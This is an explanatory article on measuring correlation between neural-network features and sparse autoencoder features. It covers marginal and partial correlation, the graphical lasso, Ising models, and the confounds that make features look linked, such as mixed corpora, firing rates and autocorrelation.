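# Marginal and conditional correlation between neural network features, and null models for testing links between them

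## What is claimed when two features are said to be linked?

Correlation between neural network features measures how far two parts of a network's internal activity rise and fall together as the network processes its inputs. A feature is a direction or unit in that activity that researchers take to represent one property of the input, for instance that a passage is in French. People who study trained networks often start with these correlations because they take little computation and require no prior theory of what the network is doing. A marginal correlation is calculated with nothing else held fixed, while a conditional correlation first takes other variables into account. A null model generates data that keeps chosen properties of the real data but removes the relation being tested, so researchers can see how much correlation would appear without that relation. Conditional correlation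 and null models come from statistics and network science, where researchers apply them to gene activity, brain scans and stock prices.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, change with the input, while the weights, the numbers learned during training, stay fixed.

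Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer takes that vector as input and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the step as a sum, which in words is:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

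At any depth, the residual stream is the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier components have added. The attention output comes from attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the vector's original length. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons.

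Neurons are inconvenient units to correlate because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using a direction in activation space for each feature, with the directions overlapping slightly. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis not yet established for large language models, but it has led much of the field to study directions instead of neurons.

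The usual way to find the directions is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE takes a token's activation vector h, turns it into a much longer list z whose entries are mostly zero, and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned dictionary, with the entries of z as the weights. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises having many nonzero entries or large ones in z, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each dictionary vector is a candidate feature, and its entry in z is the feature's activation on that token.

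This procedure produces features without labels. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description, so even the label "Python code" is based on what the feature occurs with. SAEs also have known faults that affect correlation. For example, they sometimes learn two features for one concept, and these near copies will be active together.

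### Three meanings of "linked"

Suppose an SAE has one feature that is active on Python code and another that is active on indentation at the start of a line. Across a large sample of web text, both are zero nearly everywhere, and where one is active the other often is too. A researcher who draws a line between them to show a link could mean at least three things.

A claim that two features are linked could mean only that they are active on the same inputs, which is called co-activation. Co-activation depends on the text as much as on the network. For example, a "Python code" feature and an indentation feature may be correlated on web text. In a corpus made up entirely of Python files, the "Python code" feature is active almost all the time, so its correlation with indentation may shrink to very little even though the network is the same.

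A stronger claim is that the two features are linked in the model's computation. An early layer might add the "Python code" direction to the residual stream, and a later layer might respond to that direction by adding the "indentation" direction. Or the two features might not affect each other but both contribute to the same later computation, such as predicting that the next line will begin with four spaces.

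The third reading is about what happens under an intervention, when a researcher sets a feature's activation by hand. The researcher can set "Python code" to zero and test whether "indentation" weakens, or test whether the model stops predicting indented lines. The first test measures the effect on another feature, and the second measures the effect on the output. Published work often runs the second test but presents the results in a way that suggests the first. Strictly, a direct link is a path in the network's computation by which changing one feature changes another.

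Two features can easily be linked in one of these senses but not in another. They can be active together because of a common cause, which statisticians call a confounder. In this case, the common cause is that the text is written in Python, where indentation is part of the grammar. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, give an example from genetics. Two genes on different chromosomes may both respond to temperature, and if the sample includes people from warm and cold places, the genes' activity will correlate although neither acts on the other. Conversely, a feature that suppresses another is directly linked to it, but the two would seldom be active on the same token, so a count of joint activations would miss the link.

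Interventions can also miss features that do take part in a computation. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that serve one computation. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the predicted next token. They then connected neurons that were repeatedly influential on the same prompts, rather than neurons that were active together. Raw counts would have favoured neurons that are influential everywhere, so they scored each pair by how far its count exceeded the count expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies. One of the resulting groups has six neurons in six layers and, after the article "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. Zeroing all six drastically changed the model's predictions on most such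 prompts. Zeroing any one of them did almost nothing because the others compensated, so someone testing the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

A transformer's architecture rules out some kinds of link without any experiment. In a single pass over a text, two features in the same layer cannot affect each other, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. They can only share a source or serve a common purpose in later layers. Yet correlation tends to be strongest within a layer, as Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformer Connectomics*. They correlated the size of each attention head's output with that of every other head, and attributed the strong correlations within a layer to the residual stream that all its heads take as input.

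Li and colleagues also measured the second kind of link from the weights alone, by computing how strongly the directions that one head writes into the stream line up with the directions that a later head takes in. They then compared this measure with how strongly the heads' activity was correlated. Across whole models, the two barely agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.075, GPT-2 Small −0.03 and Pythia-160M, a small research model, 0.00. Agreement varied somewhat with depth, and reached 0.40 in the earliest layers of Pythia. The comparison is rough, since the weights show only what one head could pass to another, and the measure leaves out the MLPs.

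Still, when Li and colleagues clustered the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by correlation, the clusters partly matched the roles that earlier researchers had used interventions to assign to 26 heads that work out who receives something in a sentence. The match was far closer than in a copy of the network with random weights. They say that correlation can suggest candidates for causal testing but cannot separate direct interactions from shared upstream influences.

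### How researchers draw the lines

A correlation network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose edges come from the correlations between them. The usual method, as Masuda and colleagues describe it, is to collect many samples of each variable, compute the correlation for every pair, turn the results into a graph, often by keeping only values above a threshold, and then look for clusters and hubs. Neuroscientists call the graph a functional network when the variables are signals from brain regions. Masuda and colleagues point out that "functional" here effectively means correlational, and that an edge between two regions does not imply an anatomical connection between them.

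Researchers have carried the vocabulary over to language models along with the method. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, a study that first appeared in 2025, introduced what they call graph probing. They ran a model over a passage of 256 to 1,024 tokens, recorded the activation of every neuron in a layer at every token, and computed the Pearson correlation for each pair:

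r(x, y) = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) · sd(y))

Here cov is the covariance of the two activation series and sd is the standard deviation of each. The value ranges from −1 to 1. Every pair gets an edge, so the graph is complete, with about 0.6 million entries for one layer of Pythia-160M. The "neurons" in this graph are the 768 coordinates of that layer's hidden state, not the MLP neurons described above. Features in the residual stream may lie along any direction, so there is no particular reason for one coordinate to correspond to one concept.

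Zheng and colleagues then trained simple predictors to estimate, from the graph alone, how well the model had predicted the passage. In three small models, these predictors accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of the variation, against 39 to 43 per cent for predictors that used the activations directly, even though the graph is a summary of the activations and contains no additional information. Zheng and colleagues mostly claim the first kind of link. They distinguish structural connections from functional ones and say that they study the functional ones. But elsewhere they describe the graph as "the structure of computation (how neurons connect)", which is the second kind of link and cannot be established by correlations between coordinates of one layer.

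They also make a causal claim. In five models of the Qwen2.5 family, they zeroed one per cent of the neurons in a middle layer and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by less than one per cent, while zeroing the best-connected neurons in the correlation graph reduced it by between 45.4 per cent in the smallest model and 69.8 per cent in the largest. These neurons therefore matter a great deal to the output, but because the experiment removes nodes, it does not test whether any particular edge in the graph corresponds to an effect of one neuron on another.

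Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, keep the readings further apart. They ran a biology textbook through a model from Google's Gemma family, with SAEs on two neighbouring layers, and discarded features that had little to do with biology. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passes a threshold specific to that feature. The weight of an edge between features a and b is the Jaccard index:

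J(a, b) = n(a and b) / (n(a) + n(b) − n(a and b))

where n counts sentences. If "Python code" were present in 100 sentences, "indentation" in 200, and both in 80, the index would be 80/220, or about 0.36. The division keeps very common features from dominating the graph. It does nothing about two features that share a topic.

For this graph, Winnicki and colleagues claim only that certain concepts recur together. To show that the graph is meaningful, they show that it recovers the textbook's chapters and subchapters. This is a sensible check on co-activation only, since sentences about breathing mention lungs and oxygen whatever happens inside the model. They make claims about computation only for a second graph, which connects features in the first layer to features in the next. It relies on a transcoder, a sparse model that maps the residual stream at one layer to the stream at the next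 through a set of intermediate units. An edge in this graph requires both features to be active on the same token, an active intermediate unit, and weights that line up on both sides of that unit. This is a claim of the second kind, but they hedge it by calling their scores linear approximations and do not present them as a full account of what the model computes.

An older example, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), makes only the first kind of claim. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts, where each embedding is a single vector representing a whole abstract. For each pair of features, they computed the share of abstracts activating one that also activated the other. They then kept the strongest connections that form a tree and pointed the arrows from common features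 to rarer ones. The resulting "feature families" have a broad parent and narrower children, so an arrow shows which of two features is more general. Even as a description of co-activation, this pattern was stronger in some SAEs than in others. In the smallest astronomy SAE, parents occurred with their children about eleven times as often as the children occurred with one another, while in the largest computer science SAE the ratio was only 1.2. O'Neill and colleagues did intervene on features, but they measured how this changed the results of a literature search.

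The readings of a link differ most when the arrows look most like a mechanism. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) drew an arrow from an SAE feature in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to a feature in the next whenever their activations over the tokens of a single prompt correlated above 0.9. After they removed features that are active in all sorts of text, separate clusters remained, some corresponding to a country or to a relation such as "capital city". They then intervened on whole clusters. When they suppressed the cluster for the country in the prompt and amplified another country's, the model answered for the second country 96 per cent of the time on average. A similar swap between English verbs worked 48 per cent of the time.

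That is good evidence that the clusters affect the output, at least for countries. It does not establish the arrows inside the clusters, because Deng and colleagues moved all the features of a cluster at once and did not test single arrows. Whatever one layer leaves in the residual stream is still there at the next unless something cancels it, so two SAEs on adjacent layers will often pick up the same information. This could explain many of the arrows. The correlation would then be close to perfect even though the later layer had computed nothing new.

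All of these graphs are based on features being active together, and some of that co-activation follows from the text alone. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, includes adjustable correlations between features because concepts that occur together in data tend to be active together in a network. A model could detect Python keywords in one place and leading spaces in another, with no path between the two, and the features would still correlate because people indent Python code. Which of the correlations in such a graph would appear even if the features had no direct link?

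## How do marginal and partial correlation differ?

If two quantities correlate only because both depend on a third, the correlation should disappear among cases in which the third has the same value. Shah (2025) uses the example of height and literacy in the lecture slides *Conditional independence*. Across children of different ages, the two rise together because older children are both taller and better readers. Among six-year-olds, height should not predict reading ability. The correlation across all ages is marginal, and the correlation among children of one age is conditional. Partial correlation is the most common way to calculate a conditional correlation when the variable to be held fixed takes many values, or when there are many such variables.

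### Marginal correlation

Marginal correlation is usually Pearson's coefficient r, the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. A sample adds to the covariance when both variables are on the same side of their means and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. Dividing by the standard deviations removes the units, so doubling every activation of a feature leaves r unchanged.

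Independent variables have zero correlation, but variables with zero correlation can still be dependent. If x is symmetric around zero and y = x², their correlation is zero even though x determines y completely. Zero correlation does imply independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that their joint distribution is a multidimensional bell curve.

If i and j both interact with k, they will often correlate even if they don't interact with each other. Masuda and colleagues give an example where the correlations with k are 0.7 and 0.6, and the indirect correlation between i and j is 0.4. Drawing edges only for correlations above 0.5 leaves out the indirect one. But in another trio the direct correlations might be 0.3 and 0.4, and the same threshold would remove those too. No single threshold can separate direct from indirect correlations in both trios, because the indirect correlation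 of 0.4 in the first is larger than the direct correlation of 0.3 in the second.

### Three ways to calculate partial correlation

The partial correlation of X and Y given Z is what remains of their correlation after removing the linear effect of Z from both. To calculate it, we regress X on Z, which means finding the linear function of Z that best predicts X, and subtract the prediction from X to get the residuals. We then do the same for Y. The partial correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals. Z can be one variable or thousands. In a correlation network, it is usually all N − 2 other variables.

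When Z is a single variable, the three marginal correlations are enough:

r(x, y | z) = [ r(x, y) − r(x, z) · r(y, z) ] / √( (1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²) )

The product in the numerator is the correlation that x and y would have if z fully accounted for their relationship. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variance of the residuals. For the trio with correlations of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the numerator is 0.4 − 0.42 and the partial correlation is about −0.04, so almost no correlation remains between i and j after controlling for the third feature.

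For many variables, matrix inversion gives every partial correlation at once. Let C be the covariance matrix, a table with the covariance of each pair of variables and with each variable's own variance on the diagonal. Its inverse, Ω = C⁻¹, is the precision matrix, and the partial correlation of variables i and j given all the others is:

r(i, j | rest) = −Ωᵢⱼ / √( Ωᵢᵢ · Ωⱼⱼ )

The minus sign comes from regression. In a regression that predicts variable i from all the others, the coefficient on variable j is −Ωᵢⱼ/Ωᵢᵢ, so a positive coefficient corresponds to a negative entry in Ω. If the entry is zero, variable j adds nothing to a linear prediction of variable i that already uses the rest. Epskamp and Fried (2016), in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks*, point out that rescaling these coefficients gives the same partial correlation as inverting the matrix.

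Penn State's course page *Multivariate Conditional Distribution and Partial Correlation* gives an example in which 37 people took a four-part intelligence test. Scores on the Information and Similarities parts had a marginal correlation of 0.77. Their partial correlation given the scores on the other two parts, Arithmetic and Picture Completion, was 0.71, so those two parts explain little of the relationship. If the partial correlation had been close to zero, they might have explained most of the relationship. A partial correlation can also be further from zero than the marginal one, though Penn State describes this as rare.

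### A common cause and a common effect

Suppose Z is a common cause of X and Y, with X = Z + e₁ and Y = Z + e₂, where Z, e₁ and e₂ are independent and each has variance 1. X and Y then have variance 2 and covariance 1, so their marginal correlation is 1/2. Each has correlation 1/√2 with Z. The product of those two correlations is also 1/2, so the numerator of the three-variable formula is zero, and so is the partial correlation. The best prediction of either X or Y from Z is Z itself, so regressing them on Z leaves the residuals e₁ and e₂, which are independent. The precision matrix, with rows and columns in the order X, Y, Z, has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 3), so its entry for X and Y is also zero.

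The "Python code" and indentation features would behave this way if all they shared was a response to whether the text is Python. But a zero partial correlation does not show that Z is a common cause. Suppose instead that X acts on Z and Z acts on Y, with Z = X + e₁ and Y = Z + e₂, where X and the noise terms again have variance 1. The marginal correlation of X and Y is then 0.58, and the partial correlation given Z is again zero. Setting X by hand would change Y in this chain, but not if Z were a common cause.

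A common effect reverses the pattern. Let X and Y be independent, each with variance 1, and let Z = X + Y + e, where e is independent noise with variance 1. The marginal correlation of X and Y is zero. Each correlates with Z at 1/√3, so their partial correlation given Z is (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = −0.5. The precision matrix, with rows (2, 1, −1), (1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), gives the same answer, −1/√(2 · 2). The correlation is negative because if Z is high and X is low, Y is probably high. Statisticians call Z a collider, and conditioning on it makes X and Y correlated even though they are independent.

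Conditioning on all the other variables includes conditioning on every measured collider. According to Shah, if the measured variables include every relevant one and two of them remain dependent given all the others, then one directly causes the other or both directly cause a third. Epskamp and Fried warn that an unmeasured common cause can also produce a nonzero partial correlation, which matters for learned features because an SAE may have no feature for the cause. It therefore helps to report both marginal and partial correlations. A pair with a marginal correlation near zero and a clearly negative partial correlation may have a common effect.

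### When zero means independence

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. For jointly Gaussian variables, this is equivalent to a partial correlation of zero. The means of X and Y then change linearly with Z, while their spread and their correlation with each other stay the same at every value of Z. Linear regression on Z therefore removes everything Z contributes.

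Outside the Gaussian case, conditional independence does not imply zero partial correlation, or vice versa. Let X = Z² + e₁ and Y = Z² + e₂, where Z, e₁ and e₂ are independent standard Gaussians. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. But the best straight line for predicting Z² from Z is flat, so regressing on Z removes nothing, and the partial correlation is 0.67, the same as the marginal one. Now suppose that two features correlate at 0.5 in code and at −0.5 in prose, with the same means and variances in both, and that half the sample is code and half is prose. Their partial correlation given the type of text is zero because the two halves cancel, although the features are dependent in each half.

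Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve solves the first problem. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes predicting X and Y from Z with any suitable regression method, then testing the covariance of the residuals. The test is reliable if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of samples n grows. In the Z² example, a good regression would fit the curve and remove the remaining correlation. The test would still miss the features whose correlations cancel, because it averages over all values of Z.

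Testing the residuals for dependence of any kind, not just correlation, can falsely indicate that X and Y are dependent given Z. In a counterexample from Shah and Peters, X and Y are each Z multiplied by separate, independent noise. They are conditionally independent given Z, and their residuals are uncorrelated. But a large value of Z, positive or negative, tends to make both residuals large in magnitude, so the residuals are dependent.

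They also prove that no test of conditional independence can work in general. When Z is continuous, any test that keeps its false positive rate at or below 5 per cent for every conditionally independent distribution will detect a real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, however strong the dependence is. A useful test therefore has to assume something about how X and Y depend on Z. Marginal independence is easier to test, because shuffling the values of one variable shows how large a correlation chance alone would produce. The theorem also does not apply if Z has only a few possible values, because a researcher can then test for marginal independence within each value. This is impractical when Z consists of many on/off features, since thirty of them already have more than a billion combinations of values, most of which will never occur in the data.

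### The graphical lasso

Even if a true partial correlation is zero, its estimate from a finite sample will not be, so simply inverting the covariance matrix gives a network in which every pair has an edge. The graphical lasso, which Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007) introduced in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, produces exact zeros. It chooses the precision matrix Ω that maximises:

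log det Ω − tr(SΩ) − λ Σ |Ωᵢⱼ|

where S is the covariance matrix of the sample, det is the determinant and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first two terms measure how well Ω fits the data if the data are Gaussian. The third is a charge on the size of the entries, the same kind of penalty that makes the activations of an SAE sparse, and a larger λ sets more entries to zero. The algorithm takes one variable at a time, solves a penalised regression of that variable on the others, updates the matrix, and repeats until the values settle. Friedman and colleagues' program handled 1,000 variables in about a minute on the computers of the time. The penalty also makes estimation possible with fewer samples than variables, when ordinary inversion fails.

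Friedman and colleagues tried the graphical lasso on measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 cells, for which earlier researchers had drawn a causal network. At one value of λ, it reproduced about half of that network's edges and about half of its unconnected pairs, which they call moderate agreement. When they chose λ by how well the model predicted held-out cells, the best choice was no penalty, which did not surprise them given so many cells and so few parameters.

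With less data, the choice of λ matters more. Epskamp and Fried recommend estimating a range of networks and picking one with a score that rewards fit and penalizes each edge, with a setting, γ, that controls the size of the penalty. In simulated data from 100 people on eight variables, the network selected at γ = 0 had three false edges, while 0.25 and 0.5 both gave the true structure. In real data from 221 people on 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which allow 190 possible edges, the network had 105 edges at γ = 0 and 87 at γ = 0.5, but these can't be checked against a known true network. Epskamp and Fried also caution that a missing edge is not evidence of a zero partial correlation, because the method also drops edges when the data are too noisy. It tends to miss more true edges when the real network is dense or has hubs.

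### The Ising model for on/off data

SAE features are zero on most tokens, and researchers often simplify them to on or off. For variables of this kind, the counterpart of the Gaussian model is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. With each variable x equal to 0 or 1, the model is:

P(x₁, …, x_N) ∝ exp( Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ )

The second sum counts each pair once. The numbers hᵢ are called fields and the numbers Jᵢⱼ are called couplings. Their meaning is easier to see in the formula for one variable given all the others:

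log-odds that xᵢ is on = hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxⱼ

The field is the log-odds that a variable is on when all the others are off. The coupling between two variables is the change in one variable's log-odds when the other turns on and nothing else changes. A coupling of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of zero means the two variables are conditionally independent given the rest. This holds without a Gaussian assumption, but it requires all the dependence to come from pairs. The model cannot properly represent a feature that turns on only when two others are on together.

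Fields and couplings both affect how often each variable is on. For example, if four variables form a ring, each with a field of 0.1 and a coupling of 2 to each of its two neighbours, then each is on 98 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without the couplings. Physics papers such as *Biases in Inverse Ising Estimates of Near-Critical Behaviour* (2023) usually code the variables as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which changes the values of the fields and couplings but not which couplings are zero.

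Inferring fields and couplings from data is called the inverse Ising problem. *Inverse statistical problems* (Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg, 2017) reviews its use in reconstructing protein structures, gene regulation and connections between biological neurons. Researchers have also applied the Ising model to SAE features. An exact fit requires a sum over all 2^N on/off combinations of the N variables, so it is practical only for small N. Nguyen and colleagues single out pseudo-likelihood as a particularly strong method. It avoids the sum by fitting the formula for each variable given the others. Each fit is an ordinary logistic regression, and the regressions can run in parallel. Given unlimited data, and assuming the Ising model is correct, pseudo-likelihood recovers the true couplings. *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (2010) adds the lasso penalty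 to each regression so that most couplings come out as zero.

*Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition* (2025) describes another widely used method, the mean-field approach, which estimates the couplings from the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix). So a researcher who calculates partial correlations from on/off data is in effect using an approximation to the Ising model.

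Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, worked out when zeros in the precision matrix of on/off variables match the true graph. They compared the ring of four described above with a chain that has the same fields and couplings. The chain's precision matrix has zeros exactly where there is no edge, but the ring's has no zeros, even though opposite corners have no coupling. In a chain, one variable is always enough to separate two that are not neighbours, and its effect is always linear because it has only two values. Separating opposite corners of a ring takes two variables, and linear regression cannot fully capture their combined effect.

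The error is small in this example. The partial correlation between opposite corners of the ring is about 0.003, against a marginal correlation of 0.026. But more data will not remove the error. Loh and Wainwright show that minor variants of the graphical lasso find the right graph for on/off variables if the graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, or belongs to a somewhat wider class. For most other graphs, the method settles on the wrong answer however large the sample is.

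### The cost in samples

Partial correlations need more data than marginal ones. Statisticians usually describe the error with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), because the error in z is roughly the same size whatever the true correlation is. For correlations near zero, z and r are almost equal. With L independent samples of N Gaussian variables, Masuda and colleagues give the standard deviation of z as:

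marginal: 1/√(L − 3)

partial, given all the other variables: 1/√(L − 3 − (N − 2))

Each variable held fixed therefore reduces the effective sample size by one. This reduction is minor for the two parts of the intelligence test, with 37 people and two variables held fixed, but the 95 per cent confidence interval still runs from 0.50 to 0.84.

For a large dictionary of features, partial correlations are estimated considerably less precisely than marginal ones. With N = 16,384 features and L = 20,000 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.017 for a partial correlation and 0.007 for a marginal one. The partial estimate would need 36,382 samples to match that marginal precision. With only 16,400 samples, its standard deviation rises to 0.26. With fewer samples than features, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse.

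The difference between 0.017 and 0.007 matters because there are about 134 million pairs of features. Suppose every true marginal and partial correlation is zero, and a researcher draws an edge wherever the estimate is above 0.05 or below −0.05. With 20,000 samples, chance alone would produce around 350,000 edges in the partial correlation network and almost certainly none in the marginal one. Real activations are likely to give larger errors than the formula suggests, because neighbouring tokens in a passage are not independent samples, and a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active only about twice in the whole sample.

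Masuda and colleagues give three reasons not to assume that partial correlation is the better choice. One is its larger sampling error. Another is that partial correlations are typically smaller than marginal ones and more often negative, so the larger error affects weaker values and makes the network harder to validate.

Their remaining reason is that the directions in which the data vary least have the most influence on the precision matrix. A covariance matrix can be broken down into separate directions of variation, each with its own variance, and inverting the matrix turns a variance v into 1/v. In stock market data, the directions with the least variance are indistinguishable from those in random data. The strongest pattern in a matrix of partial correlations can therefore be mostly noise, even when the strongest pattern in the marginal correlations is real.

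Partial correlation has sometimes given more plausible results than marginal correlation. Masuda and colleagues cite brain studies in which partial correlation networks resembled the anatomical connections more closely than marginal correlation networks. They also describe a comparison of stock market indices from 57 countries between 2005 and 2014, in which the groupings from partial correlations better matched a general understanding of the world economy. The brain studies are stronger evidence because researchers can measure anatomical connections separately, whereas the judgement about stock markets depends on what the researchers expected.

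## When do shared input statistics alone make two features look linked?

A partial correlation can only remove the influence of measured variables, so it helps to know what makes features correlate when the network does not link them. The causes lie in the text, the network, and the tools researchers use to find features and count how often they are active together.

### Mixed kinds of text

Suppose 10 per cent of the tokens in a corpus are code. Two features are each active on 20 per cent of code tokens and 1 per cent of other tokens, and they are independent within each group. Each feature is then active on 2.9 per cent of all tokens (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01).

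If the features were also independent across the whole corpus, they would be active together on 0.029² of tokens, or 0.084 per cent. Instead, they are active together on 0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.01², or 0.409 per cent, which is 4.9 times as often. Their correlation is about 0.12.

For any two features that are independent within each of two domains, the covariance is:

cov = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

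where p is the share of tokens that are code, a₁ and a₀ are the first feature's rates of activity in code and elsewhere, and b₁ and b₀ are the second feature's. The features correlate whenever both rates differ between the domains. If one feature is more common in code and the other is less common there, the correlation is negative.

The correlation also depends on p. In the example, it falls to 0.03 with 1 per cent code instead of 10, and it is zero with only code.

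Collecting more text from the same mixture does not help. With a million independent tokens, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.12 is more than 100 standard errors from zero. A significance test would correctly show that the correlation is real, but not whether the two features are linked.

Splitting the corpus into code and prose would remove this correlation, but code is itself a mixture of languages, and a Python file is a mixture of imports, comments and functions. Geneticists have the same difficulty. Temperature is only one common cause that can make genes correlate, and Masuda and colleagues also mention age and laboratory effects whose exact origin is often unknown.

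Position in the text can also act as a domain. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied SAE features active on more than 10 per cent of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Some track distance from the start of the sentence and others distance from the start of the paragraph. Features that correlated with distance from the last full stop also correlated with distance from the last line break, because full stops and line breaks tend to occur together. Even a network with random weights could show such correlations, since it would receive the same text.

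### Common and rare features

A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. Features with high firing rates get higher raw counts, but they are often the least informative. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that the SAE features ranked highest by firing rate in small Pythia models were always on and all had "the" as their top token.

Most measures of co-activation try to correct for this, with mixed success. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), a study of how SAE features group together, lists several. The overlap coefficient divides the number of joint activations by the number of activations of the rarer feature. Simple matching is the share of tokens on which the two features agree, whether both are on or both are off. The phi coefficient, φ, is Pearson's correlation applied to on/off variables. All the pairs in this table are exactly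 independent:

| Firing rates | Jaccard index | Overlap coefficient | Simple matching | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1% and 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% and 80% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 |

A single threshold on any of the first three measures would therefore treat some independent pairs as linked and others as unlinked.

*A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same Jaccard index of 0.6 can mean a strong positive association or a strong negative one. For example, two features that are each active on 80 of 100 tokens must overlap on at least 60, and an overlap of exactly 60 gives an index of 0.6, the lowest possible for this pair. Two features that are each active on 8 of 100 tokens and overlap on 6 also have an index of 0.6, although independent features would overlap on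 only 0.64 tokens on average.

The problem also affects claims that two features are different. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature novel if its Jaccard index with every feature in a reference SAE is below 0.1. The paper also tested random sets of tokens, each the same size as a feature's own set. These routinely fell below 0.1 too, so some features counted as novel only because they were rare.

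Dividing the number of joint activations by the number expected under independence has the opposite fault. If two features are each active on one token in 10,000, independence predicts 0.01 joint activations in a million tokens. A single joint activation then gives a ratio of 100.

φ is zero for independent features whatever their firing rates, but the rates still limit how large it can be. If one feature is active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and another on 10 per cent, φ cannot exceed 0.095, even if the rare feature is never active without the common one. At the other extreme, two features that are each active on 1 per cent of tokens and never together have a φ of only −0.01. Among sparse features, a perfect exclusion looks almost the same as independence.

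This makes averages of φ hard to interpret. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measured φ for about 209 million pairs of SAE features in GPT-2 Large and found an average size of about 0.002. On an average token, 64 of the SAE's 20,480 features were active, an average firing rate of 0.3 per cent. Two features with that rate that never fired together would have a φ of −0.003. An average of 0.002 could therefore come from a dictionary in which most pairs rarely fire together, and we can learn little from it about the few pairs that are strongly associated.

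Mainali and colleagues instead recommend the log odds ratio, which they call α. For two on/off variables, it equals the coupling in the Ising model, and it is centred on zero for independent pairs at any firing rate.

However, α does not correct for mixed text. In the code example, the odds that the second feature is active are 6.2 times as high when the first one is, which gives an α of 1.8. Mainali and colleagues' model of independence assumes that every site in the sample is equally likely to contain a given species. The equivalent assumption, that every token is equally likely to activate a given feature, fails when a corpus contains both code and prose.

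### Neighbouring tokens

Nearby tokens usually share a topic and a language, so a feature that is active on one token is often active on the next, a pattern called autocorrelation. Two features that each switch on and off only a few times in a sample can easily line up by chance, however many tokens the sample contains.

The usual remedy is to replace the number of tokens, N, with a smaller effective sample size. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace one of the earliest versions to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. It applies to two uncorrelated series in which each value depends directly only on the one before:

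effective N = N · (1 − ρₓρᵧ) / (1 + ρₓρᵧ)

where ρₓ and ρᵧ are the correlations between neighbouring values in each series. If both are 0.9, then 20,000 tokens are worth only about 2,100 independent ones. The standard deviation of the correlation rises from 0.007 to 0.022.

That matters a lot when there are many pairs. In the earlier example of 16,384 features and a threshold of 0.05, chance produced almost no edges in the marginal correlation network. If every feature had an autocorrelation of 0.9, chance would produce about three million edges.

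A more general formula adds up the autocorrelation at every distance k:

effective N = N / [ 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/N) ρₓ(k) ρᵧ(k) ]

Both formulas depend on the product of the two autocorrelations. Two features that each persist for whole paragraphs therefore need a large correction, while a pair needs none if one of its features switches on and off at random. Afyouni and colleagues found that the right correction also varied substantially from pair to pair in brain scans, so they argue against using one correction for a whole data set. They also point out that the older formulas assume a true correlation of zero, and they derive a version without this assumption.

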